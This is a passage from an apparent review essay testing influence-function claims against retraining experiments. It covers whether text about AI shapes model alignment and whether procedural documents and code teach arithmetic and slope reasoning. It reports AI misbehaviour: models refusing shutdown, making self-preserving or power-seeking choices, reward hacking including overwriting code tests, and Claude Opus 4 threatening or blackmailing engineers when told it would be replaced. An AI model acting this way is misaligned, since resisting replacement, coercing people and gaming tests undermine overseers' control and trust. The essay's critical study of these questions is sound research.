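The influence scores describe pretrained models, while the refusal came from an assistant that had also been fine-tuned. Suppose that stories like the Hal scene raise a pretrained model's probability of refusing shutdown from 1 to 4 per cent. One developer fine-tunes the model to give frank, lifelike answers, and it refuses 60 per cent of the time, while another fine-tunes the same pretrained model by rewarding it for accepting correction, and it refuses 0.1 per cent of the time. The stories' influence scores are the same for both assistants, so they can't explain why one refuses so much more often than the other.

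Texts about AI can still help explain why the model already gave some refusals that fine-tuning could strengthen. Fine-tuning that rewards a model's own answers can only reward answers the model sometimes gives. If pretraining had made refusal extremely rare, the model might never have refused during this kind of fine-tuning. Experiments on where such answers come from therefore need to measure the model both before and after fine-tuning.

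### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text, a stage they call midtraining. Training one model from start to finish cost about $35,000.

The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered pretraining text. For a second model, they removed documents about AI using a list of keywords, which flagged 9.3 per cent of the text, and replaced them with more copies of other documents. They trained other models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AIs face a high-stakes choice and act either well or badly. The synthetic documents took forms such as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film plots, and made up about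 1 per cent of the text when the researchers added them throughout training.

The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own values. The misaligned action usually helps the AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid being shut down. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles but not for the 1,503 based on textbooks.

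The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training, which here means fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. The figures after post-training are for models told "You are an AI assistant."

| Training text | Articles, before | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
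| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Misaligned AIs added in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 46.8 | 41.3 |
| Misaligned AIs added at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Aligned AIs added at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 13.5 |

The models that received synthetic documents late in training give the clearest evidence. Random guessing would select the misaligned action 50 per cent of the time. The 44.7 and 50.8 per cent in the first column are close to that, but 73.5 per cent is far above it and 0.9 per cent is far below. The effect also carries over to the textbook questions, though these concern the same kinds of dilemma.

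The effect of removing natural text about AI is harder to interpret. If the unfiltered model guessed more often, its rate would move towards 50 per cent without any change in its preferences. Guessing could explain the whole gap on the article questions only if the unfiltered model guessed on about 72 per cent of them and the filtered model never guessed. That seems unlikely, since the two models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after post-training. More guessing could still explain part of the gap, and the unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one answer position.

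The filter was also broad. It removed any document that named a famous fictional AI, an AI laboratory or a common technical term, or that mentioned something like a robot together with a negative word. The most frequent triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks". Tice and colleagues accepted many unnecessary removals to make sure they caught the negative portrayals. The result therefore can't show whether science fiction, articles about AI risk or ordinary technical writing made the difference.

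### What remains after post-training

Post-training removed most of the effect of the misaligned documents added at the end. On the article questions, the gap between the model trained on them and the unfiltered model shrank from 29 percentage points to about 6. The effect of the aligned documents persisted more. With a system prompt asking the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

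The model trained throughout on texts about misaligned AIs ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They can't explain why this model's misalignment rate fell early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on such texts. The prediction that more text about misaligned AIs produces a more misaligned assistant therefore failed in one of their three conditions.

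The timing of the misaligned documents mattered more than their quantity. The model trained on them only at the very end received about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth as many as the model trained on them throughout, yet it had changed much more before post-training. Influence scores don't account for when a document appeared in training, so they could miss much of what determined the outcome here.

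Tice and colleagues list several limitations. They trained each model only once, so their standard errors cover different wordings of the questions but not different training runs. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, not on tasks that require many steps. Much of the safety data in post-training concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so training aimed at self-preservation might remove more of the effect. The rates in the table also don't measure self-preservation separately, because they pool questions on deception, power-seeking and other topics.

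The synthetic documents resembled the test much more than ordinary web text does. For each article question, about 2,800 documents showed AIs in a similar situation choosing the misaligned action, and about as many showed them choosing the aligned one. Even the smallest condition added the equivalent of about a million 512-token passages, whereas an influence score estimates the effect of a single passage.

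### Documents that describe a behaviour without showing it

Grosse and colleagues' imitation claim is that a model may copy examples of a behaviour, or may learn from a description that AIs behave in a certain way. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility with models at Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by violating the intent of a request, for example by changing the tests meant to check a piece of code.

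The researchers wrote two sets of synthetic documents, one claiming that Claude often engages in reward hacking and one claiming that it never does. Neither set demonstrated reward hacking. Both mentioned the relevant keywords about equally often, which helps separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the words used to make it. They then trained pretrained models further on one set or the other.

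| Model | Reward hacking before (%) | After documents saying Claude does it (%) | After documents saying Claude never does it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

The two training sets used the same vocabulary but had opposite effects on these models, so shared wording can't explain the result. The smaller models were less consistent. The second-largest model in the series didn't reward hack more after training on the first set, and the smallest didn't reward hack less after training on the second. The smallest model also had trouble keeping to the task.

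The notes that models wrote before answering changed more regularly. In the largest model, the share of notes containing reasoning about how to get a high reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent after the first set of documents. The increase was greater in larger models, which is some direct evidence that the effect of such text grows with model size. The largest model's share also rose after the second set, to 2.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of those documents discuss how to maximize reward by doing what users want.

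Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects, including attempts to overwrite code tests, which had already been rare. Some smaller effects remained. In another experiment, the researchers first trained models to be helpful, which made reward-seeking rare, and then rewarded them for hacking in a simple environment. Models previously trained on texts saying that Claude hacks then sought reward substantially more often than the others. Such texts can apparently leave a tendency that ordinary tests don't detect until later training brings it out.

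Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary and call the large volume of synthetic text a key limitation. The documents also name Claude and describe exactly the behaviour being tested, so their connection to an assistant's reply is much stronger than that of a story about a man in a desert.

Models also seem to pick up ideas about AI from research papers. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a paper in which Anthropic researchers report evidence that earlier alignment papers influenced a model's behaviour in some of their tests. The researchers also suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate reward hacking with other misbehaviour, so training a model to hack could make it misbehave more widely. They hypothesize that telling the model that hacking is acceptable breaks this association.

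### Rankings tested on fine-tuning data

Other studies rank individual examples by influence and then retrain. They concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. The reference list of *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists it as a withdrawn submission to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

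*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that approximations to influence functions could identify training examples that made a model more misaligned and others that made it less so. This agrees with the retraining experiments of Kowal and colleagues, who also found that examples within one category of bad data differ in how much harm they do.

But the researchers couldn't explain why the influential examples had more effect. They rated the examples on a set of criteria and found that influence correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was. Filtering by those ratings and retraining worked less well than filtering by influence. The most and least influential examples also differed between models.

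This result supports the scores but weakens the case for explaining them by reading the top documents. The ranking picked out effective data, but people who examined that data couldn't tell what made it effective. For the shutdown query, readers found a theme, the wish to survive, but nobody had tested whether the documents were effective. The theme could be right, but the fact that readers find it plausible is little evidence that it caused the high scores.

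*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies models that became misaligned through training on medical, legal or security data. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity with short descriptive labels, and weakened or strengthened them. In Google's Gemma 3, weakening a feature labelled "AI Colonization Briefing" strongly reduced misalignment in all three domains. In a Llama model, strengthening one labelled "Assistant role-claims" cut the misalignment rate after medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent.

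The first result would make sense if models that learn to give bad advice reuse an idea of hostile AI from pretraining. However, the feature's label is only an interpretation, and the experiment doesn't show which documents created the feature. In two other models, weakening the features that most effectively caused misalignment didn't reverse it.

Training on positive text about AI has so far given little protection against emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (Tennant, 2025) reports small improvements from fine-tuning on optimistic opinions about the future of AI. Tice and colleagues tested whether their aligned documents protected against emergent misalignment and found negative results.

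### What Anthropic says about fiction

In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. Anthropic said it believed the source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and "interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). The news article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* quotes a technical post in which the company's researchers say the model most likely learned such behaviour through science fiction.

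Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* reports Anthropic's statement that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never blackmail anyone in testing, whereas earlier ones did so up to 96 per cent of the time. The company found that alignment improved when it trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (the principles Claude is meant to follow) and on stories about AIs behaving admirably.

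The success of this remedy doesn't show what caused the blackmail. Good examples could reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from crime novels or from reasoning about its goals. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding aligned documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions by 36 percentage points, while removing text about AI lowered it by 14, so most of the improvement from the added documents can't have come from cancelling out what the model had learned from existing texts about AI. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require training comparable models with and without the science fiction.

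### From text about AI to the documents in the ranking

The training experiments support the claim that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but they don't show that the documents with distant themes at the top of Grosse and colleagues' list do so. Tice and colleagues' filter would remove a document that calls Hal by its full name, HAL 9000. But the desert story and the argument between body parts, as printed, contain no AI terms, so the filter would probably leave both in the training data. These two documents may contribute to the misaligned choices that the filtered model still made, or they may have no effect.

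None of the experiments described here selected pretraining documents by their influence on a model's refusal to be shut down, added or removed them, and measured the refusal again. Tice and colleagues leave finding the pretraining data that most affects alignment to future work, and cite the 2023 study as an example of the approach. Grosse and colleagues say that altering the influential documents could help show which aspects of them matter, but they tested only word order and left the rest to later research.

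Such a test would have to treat stories about AI and human survival separately. If only the AI stories changed the refusal, imitation could still explain it, but the model would be generalizing less abstractly than the desert story suggests.

Tice and colleagues have some evidence on how much stories affect a model's answers. They trained filtered models on two kinds of fiction during midtraining. The first was 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The second was 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special token. Both kinds worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. The model trained on the second kind did do better than the unfiltered model when the prompt identified it as that character.

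One explanation the researchers offer is that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery. Another is that a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be unable to apply good behaviour in everyday scenes to decisions about power or shutdown. Anthropic reported that stories help, but it attributed the benefit to stories and documents about the constitution together, so its report doesn't show whether stories help on their own. The weak results at 6.9 billion parameters don't refute the ranking for the shutdown query, because Grosse and colleagues found their most abstract matches in a model more than seven times as large.

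## Do documents that show procedures cause mathematical reasoning?

Ruis and colleagues concluded that language models solve simple mathematical problems with methods learned from documents that show similar calculations, rather than by retrieving the answers. This conclusion should be easier to test than the claims about abstraction and shutdown, because the problems have definite answers and known methods. Their own retraining experiments cover only fine-tuning, but other groups have pretrained models on different amounts of code, which Ruis and colleagues consider important for reasoning.

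### The models, the questions and the documents

Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They sampled six 512-token documents from every training batch, for a total of 5 million. Unlike a TF-IDF filter, this sampling doesn't favour documents that share words with a query.

The researchers used 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries for each model. Twenty of the reasoning queries, the same for both models, were about the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and linear equations for the larger one, such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose reasoning tasks that the model got right at least 80 per cent of the time, and equal numbers of factual questions that it answered correctly and incorrectly.

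A worked solution is usually longer than a factual answer, so they divided each influence score by the information content of the completion:

$$\text{influence per nat} = \frac{\text{influence score}}{-\log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A completion with a probability of about 0.7 per cent contains 5 nats.

The scores combine two versions of each model. The researchers computed the curvature and the documents' gradients from the base model, but took the queries' gradients from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, which also wrote the solutions. Following the 2024 paper in which Bae and colleagues introduced SOURCE, they treated the curvature for the fine-tuning stage as the identity matrix. This in effect assumes that fine-tuning preserves every shift in the pretrained parameters equally, and the ranking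 could change if it doesn't. The PBRF doesn't straightforwardly justify these scores, because it describes a single finished model.

### Similar influence across questions of one type

If a model applies one method to every slope question, a document that teaches the method should help with all of them. To test this, Ruis and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between two queries' influence scores across all 5 million documents, for many pairs of queries. They found clear positive correlations for many pairs of reasoning questions of the same type, and mostly none for pairs of factual questions.

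With 5 million documents, almost any correlation is statistically significant. By the usual formula, even one of 0.01 would be more than 20 standard errors from zero. The size of the correlations is therefore more informative than their significance, which the researchers stress. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions.

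Questions of one type also resemble each other on the surface. The researchers therefore wrote control queries that look like the reasoning questions but need no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" This query correlated with the smaller model's real slope questions at only 0.05 on average. They then counted how many of the 190 possible pairs within each type had a higher correlation than any question of that type had with other kinds of query:

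| Model and task | Pairs above that level | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, arithmetic | 84 | 0.96 |
| 7 billion, slopes | 120 | 0.88 |
| 35 billion, slopes | 138 | 0.96 |
| 35 billion, linear equations | 34 | 0.95 |

The researchers conclude that superficial similarities can explain most of the correlation for linear equations, so their claim about procedures depends on the other three rows.

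Formatting matters in those rows too. Two slope solutions by the larger model that differed only in their numbers correlated at 0.89. Two solutions by the smaller model used the same formula and reached the same answer but had different line breaks, and they correlated at 0.55. The researchers acknowledge that both procedure and formatting contribute.

The control queries can't separate the effect of procedure from the effect of wording, because they match the real questions in topic but not in how the solution is worded. The answer to the control about the slope of −22 mostly repeats the given number, whereas the real slope solutions go through the same steps in nearly the same sentences. A better control would use the same sentences for a different calculation, or explain the same calculation differently.

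The scores may also reflect the wording of a solution more than its arithmetic. Suppose a solution has 50 ordinary words, each with a probability of 0.8, and ten calculated digits, each with a probability of 0.99. The words then contribute about 11 nats to the solution's negative log-probability and the digits only 0.1, so nearly all of the total comes from how the model phrases its explanation. This would fit Ruis and colleagues' observation that the numbers hardly seem to affect the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers, which they left out of the calculation, may determine the numbers instead. Scoring only the calculated digits would help distinguish these explanations.

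The average correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.02 over 36 shared prompts, and 0.03 for the slope questions alone. Ruis and colleagues connect this to the finding that larger models draw on more abstract documents. But both models had the same training data and could solve the slope questions, so if particular procedural documents taught them the method, one would expect them to share some sources. They may have learned from different texts, or the scores may vary a lot from one trained model to another. Training a second 7-billion-parameter model with a different seed would test the second explanation.

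### How much a single document matters

Documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning than on factual answers, and that influence varied less from question to question. The difference was greater for the larger model. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models rely less on any single document when they reason and draw on a more general set of documents.

However, a model that retrieved each step from a different document could produce the same result. Suppose a factual answer contains 5 nats, and a document stating the fact adds 0.1 to the answer's log-probability, or 0.02 per nat. A three-step solution contains 15 nats, and a document stating one of the steps also adds 0.1, which is less than 0.007 per nat. Yet the model depends on the second document for that step as much as it depends on the first for the fact.

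The researchers expected influence to be more concentrated in a few documents for facts than for reasoning, but for the larger model it was slightly more concentrated for reasoning. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact in many documents before memorizing it, or that the result may be noise. The question with the most concentrated influence asks for the slope between (41, 23) and (18, 92), and its top document is about a lunar eclipse over a Pacific island in 1946. No other query had an unrelated document in first place, but the researchers saw seemingly irrelevant documents more often in the larger model's rankings than in the smaller one's.

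### Where the answers ranked

To look for retrieval more directly, Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for each query, or 0.01 per cent of the sample. They used keywords, asked a larger Cohere model to find answers, and checked the results by hand. For this part they first divided each score by the size of the document's gradient, to reduce noise. They found the answer for these shares of the queries:

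| Model | Factual queries (%) | Reasoning queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55 | 7.4 |
| 35 billion | 30 | 0 |

The 7.4 per cent figure represents two queries, although two out of 40 would be 5 per cent. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain that model's lower rate.

The comparison is not quite equal, because a factual answer can come from one document, while an answer to a reasoning question counts only if the documents cover every step. The answers might also have been missing from the sample, so the researchers searched a random part of the 5 million documents as well. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents outside the top 500 that state the result of a step. For one question, they found the results of both steps, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st.

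This check is useful for arithmetic but not for the other two tasks. The search outside the top 500 found only three results of reasoning steps for slopes and linear equations combined. All of the larger model's reasoning queries were about slopes or linear equations, so its 0 per cent may simply mean that the sample contained almost no answers to find.

Documents that state the result of a reasoning step sometimes ranked high. In a further count for the smaller model, 9 of 43 such documents and 35 of 73 documents that answer a factual question were in the top 0.02 per cent, where a random document would almost never appear. The count seems to include some documents that the researchers found because they ranked high, which would inflate both shares. Still, it suggests that stated results matter for reasoning, though less than they do for facts.

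A low rank also doesn't rule out retrieval when a fact is very common. Thousands of web pages probably contain "5 − 3 = 2", and one more copy can hardly change a model that has already learned it, as with the common facts that Chang and colleagues traced. Library opening dates are much rarer, so one more copy could change the model noticeably. The contrast between factual and reasoning queries could therefore partly reflect how well the model has learned each answer.

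### Procedures and code in the rankings

The best evidence for procedures comes from the slope questions. Ruis and colleagues found documents that show how to calculate a slope among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. They found 20 such documents, 7 with code and 13 with equations, and many appeared in the top 100 for several questions. One is a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points, and another is a multiple-choice question about the slope formula.

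So many documents about slopes are unlikely to have reached the top 100 out of 5 million by chance. But they share the word "slope" and the notation for coordinates with the queries, so a word search might have found them too. Ruis and colleagues don't report a word-search baseline. One document appeared in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step arithmetic questions. It contains worked exercises on the order of operations, and one exercise includes the step 5 − 3 = 2, which is also part of one of the queries. Since the document shows the method for every question and also states an intermediate result for one of them, we can't tell from its rank which of these mattered.

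The researchers also asked the larger Cohere model to describe how the top 500 documents relate to each reasoning query. It often labelled the connection as similar arithmetic on other numbers. These labels are rough. The researchers dropped the label for step-by-step reasoning because the model applied it to almost every document. For the smaller model's slope questions, it used "other types of maths" 10,787 times for 10,000 query-document pairs, so it must have applied the label to some pairs more than once. The researchers also don't report labels for random documents, which would show how often the model applies mathematical labels to ordinary text.

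Code and related sources were overrepresented in the rankings for reasoning. Texts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, were 50 times as common in the smaller model's top 50 documents as in the training data, and 62 times as common in the larger model's. Other code was about twice as common as expected in much of the top part of the rankings.

Code was similarly overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that make the solutions less likely, so its overrepresentation at the top doesn't show that code teaches reasoning. It was also overrepresented for the control queries that need no reasoning. Code may therefore make structured answers much more likely or much less likely, whether or not they involve a calculation. The rankings don't predict whether a model trained on less code would reason better or worse. Ruis and colleagues leave open which kinds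 of code help and which hurt.

### What the sample could have missed

Ruis and colleagues raise another explanation that would reverse their conclusion. The models might depend on documents so rare that a sample of 5 million contains none of them. The top-ranked documents would then be relatively unimportant texts on the same subject, and the full training data might contain highly influential answers.

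They consider this unlikely because the top documents are clearly relevant, many results of steps are in the sample but rank low, and the correlations largely disappear for the control queries. They also think it implausible that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

The last argument is strong for arithmetic, since simple sums are very common. The others are weaker because finding relevant documents in the sample doesn't rule out more influential ones in the rest of the data, and the correlations may partly reflect layout.

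The fitted distribution of scores also gives their reply some support. For reasoning questions that the larger model answered correctly, the score falls with rank $r$ roughly as $r^{-0.36}$ over the top 500. If the same curve held outside the sample, searching ten times as many documents would multiply the top score by about 2.3, and searching a thousand times as many would multiply it by about 12. For the shutdown query in the 2023 study, searching ten times as many documents would multiply the top score by about six. The reasoning lists should therefore depend less on which documents were sampled than the shutdown list does. But an extrapolation can't rule out a separate group of rare documents that don't follow the curve.

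A more serious alternative is that the important documents are very common. A model could memorize the results of small subtractions from thousands of pages and learn from worked examples how to arrange them into a solution. It would then use both retrieval and a procedure, and no single page with a subtraction would rank high in influence.

Ruis and colleagues also checked their code. On GPT-2, their scores correlated at 0.993 with those from the public EK-FAC implementation, and the two top-50 lists shared 46.7 documents on average. The public code couldn't handle models above about 1 billion parameters, so they couldn't repeat this comparison on the models they studied. The agreement makes a programming error less likely, but both programs use the same approximation and would share its flaws. For the larger model, they also split the curvature matrices into four blocks. On GPT-2, scores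 computed with this and the other shortcuts correlated at 0.93 with those from the full calculation.

### Removing high-scoring examples and fine-tuning again

Ruis and colleagues also tested whether removing high-scoring examples harms a model. In each experiment, they fine-tuned a pretrained model, scored the fine-tuning data against 50 validation examples, removed the highest-scoring examples, and fine-tuned the original model again with five seeds. For comparison, they instead removed either random examples or examples chosen by comparing gradients without a curvature correction.

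They began with GPT-2 and about 4,700 passages from Wikipedia, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Removing the 300 passages with the highest influence raised perplexity to 23.05, compared with 22.15 for random removal and 22.45 for the plain gradient comparison. The difference from random removal is reliable but small, equivalent to a drop of about 0.04 in the average log-probability per token.

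A second GPT-2 experiment used influence scores to select passages to keep for training. Its table describes removing the lowest-scoring passages, but the counts it lists probably refer to passages kept, because perplexity after random selection falls from 27.40 to 24.85 as the count grows from 50 to 300. A figure caption also suggests this. With 50 passages, perplexity was 25.96 when they were chosen by influence and 27.40 when they were chosen at random, so the high-scoring passages were more useful.

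The next tests used a 7-billion-parameter model called Command 2, which is not one of the two models in the main study. DROP is a set of reading-comprehension questions, some of which require addition, subtraction or counting. RACE is a set of multiple-choice questions about texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent after removal:

| Data and examples removed | Random | Gradient comparison | Influence |
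|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, 500 of 8,000 | 61 | 55 | 51 |
| DROP, 1,000 | 60 | 49 | 50 |
| DROP, 1,500 | 56 | 44 | 40 |
| DROP, 2,000 | 57 | 43 | 38 |
| RACE, 1,000 of 10,000 | 85 | 84 | 80 |
| RACE, 1,500 | 83 | 78 | 76 |
| RACE, 2,000 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| RACE, 2,500 | 81 | 79 | 74 |

These results support the influence scores. The scores estimate changes in log-probability, and it wasn't obvious that ranking examples by them would also identify those that affect whether the model answers correctly. The curvature correction mattered less here than on GPT-2, and for DROP with 1,000 examples removed, the comparison without it did just as well.

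The tests don't settle the claim about pretraining. They start from a model that can already read and calculate, and the removed examples may mainly have taught it what kind of answer to give. All the fine-tuning examples come from the same dataset as the test questions. In pretraining, a model starts from random parameters and has to learn these abilities, and the relevant texts are a tiny share of the data. Removing the 20 slope documents found in the sample would probably change little, because the rest of the corpus likely contains many more like them.

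The researchers also don't report whether the removed examples showed procedures. A large drop in accuracy confirms that the ranking found useful data, but not that the data are useful because they show procedures. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment on part of the pretraining data of a 7-billion-parameter model, but call this incredibly expensive.

### Pretraining with more or less code

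Other researchers have changed the amount of code in pretraining. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, first posted in August 2024, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Ruis and colleagues cite the results as evidence that code is important for reasoning.

In one comparison, a model with 470 million parameters trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Another trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90 per cent text. The second model's reasoning score was 8.8 per cent higher in relative terms (about 54 rather than 50, for example), although it had seen less than half as much text. A third model, trained on equal amounts of text and code throughout, scored only 3.2 per cent higher than the first, so the order of training seems to matter as well as the amount of code.

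This is a proper counterfactual test on pretraining data, but Aryabumi and colleagues measured a different kind of reasoning. They describe their 11 reasoning benchmarks as language tasks, such as answering questions, completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to. The result suggests that code has broad benefits, not that a model learns to calculate a slope from programs that calculate slopes. They also removed StackExchange, the most overrepresented source in the rankings, from the text data, so the comparison can't test its effect.

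The type of code also affected the results. Python problems with formally verified solutions improved reasoning by 9 per cent compared with code from the web. These problems contain worked procedures, but they are also cleaner than web code, so either difference could explain the gain.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, came closer to testing the mathematical claim. They pretrained models with 374 million parameters on mixtures of web text and public code, using five random seeds for each mixture. In one series, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and code replaced up to 90 per cent of the text. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added as many as 132 billion tokens of code. They also trained models on extra text instead of code, to separate the effect of code from that of more data.

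Training on more code improved models' performance on arithmetic and on translating sentences into formal notation, but it could reduce performance on tasks about grammar, word forms and knowledge of the world. The arithmetic gain is therefore unlikely to be just part of a general improvement.

This result supports the idea that code helps with mathematics, and the use of five seeds makes it more reliable than a comparison of two models. But Petty and colleagues changed the share of code as a whole. A program that calculates a slope differs from ordinary text in its procedure, its strict syntax and its number of symbols, and any of these could help a model with arithmetic. Their models were also about a nineteenth the size of the smaller model Ruis and colleagues studied.

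To test the claim about procedures, researchers would have to keep the amount of code and mathematics constant. They could train one model without documents that show how to calculate a slope and another without documents that only state the slopes of particular lines. In both cases, they would replace the missing text with other mathematics. If the claim is right, the first model should do worse than the second on new slope questions. Both models would need to be large enough to learn the task, so the experiment would be expensive.

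### Changing the examples that the scores identify

Two studies used influence scores to choose changes to fine-tuning data. Kou, Tian and colleagues (*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, 2025) used EK-FAC to find out which examples make correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems more likely. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model, on 17,000 problems with long worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Difficult mathematics problems had high average influence scores for both subjects, while easy programming problems scored highest for programming.

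They then replaced easy mathematics problems with harder ones and hard programming problems with easier ones, and fine-tuned again. They also tried the reverse. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and on two larger sets of mathematics and programming problems:

| Model and data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
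|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7 billion, harder maths and easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7 billion, easier maths and harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14 billion, original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14 billion, harder maths and easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| 14 billion, easier maths and harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

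The mixture suggested by the scores did best or tied for best in every column. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the doubling from 10 to 20 per cent means six correct answers instead of three. Kou and colleagues say the reverse mixture gave the worst results, but it beat the original data on both AIME sets with the smaller model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the replacement problems. Results on the larger test sets fit the prediction better, though the gains over the original data were at most 1.5 percentage points.

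Another experiment is more relevant to procedures. Many of the worked solutions include a search for a second method after the right answer, which earlier researchers had criticized as overthinking. Deleting this search from an example lowered that example's influence on correct answers. Kou and colleagues then used GPT-4o to delete such searches from all the fine-tuning data and retrained the model. Accuracy fell from 77.2 to 73.8 per cent on MATH500 and from 33.8 to 32.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench.

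In this experiment, the retraining result matched the scores' prediction that a particular part of a procedure would help. Removing these passages also shortened the examples, so cutting an equal amount of other text would have been a useful control. The experiment can't compare procedures with stated answers, because all the fine-tuning examples included worked solutions. It also started from a model that could already do a good deal of mathematics.

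*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares removing high-scoring examples with replacing their responses. The researchers fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and ranked the data by influence on answers in which a model declines a question it can't answer reliably. Deleting the 2.5 per cent of the data selected this way, or doubling its weight, had weak and inconsistent effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions in those examples but replacing the responses changed the models' behaviour much more. This also had a larger effect than replacing the responses in random examples.

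Refusals of harmful requests showed a similar pattern. On one standard test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting the examples with the highest scores for refusal lowered this to 82.5, slightly higher than the 80.6 after random deletion. Rewriting the responses in the high-scoring examples to comply lowered it to 41.6, compared with 63.1 after rewriting random examples. On another test, rewriting high-scoring and random examples had almost the same effect.

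The weak effect of deletion gives reason to doubt the claim about procedures, because deletion is much closer than rewriting to what an influence score estimates. This weak effect seems to conflict with the results on DROP, but Ruis and colleagues removed a larger share of the data there, between 6 and 25 per cent, and tested the model on questions from the same dataset. The success of rewriting is harder to interpret, since a new response teaches the model something that the original example did not. It shows that the scores can be used to find examples worth rewriting, but doesn't confirm that the original responses caused the behaviour.

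The researchers did not test mathematics or pretraining, and they think their approach works best for behaviours with an obvious opposite, such as refusing or complying. For mathematics, one could keep the problems and final answers in high-scoring documents but replace the worked steps with unrelated text of the same length. If models trained on this version did worse on new problems than models trained on data with the same change made to random mathematics documents, that would be evidence that the steps matter.
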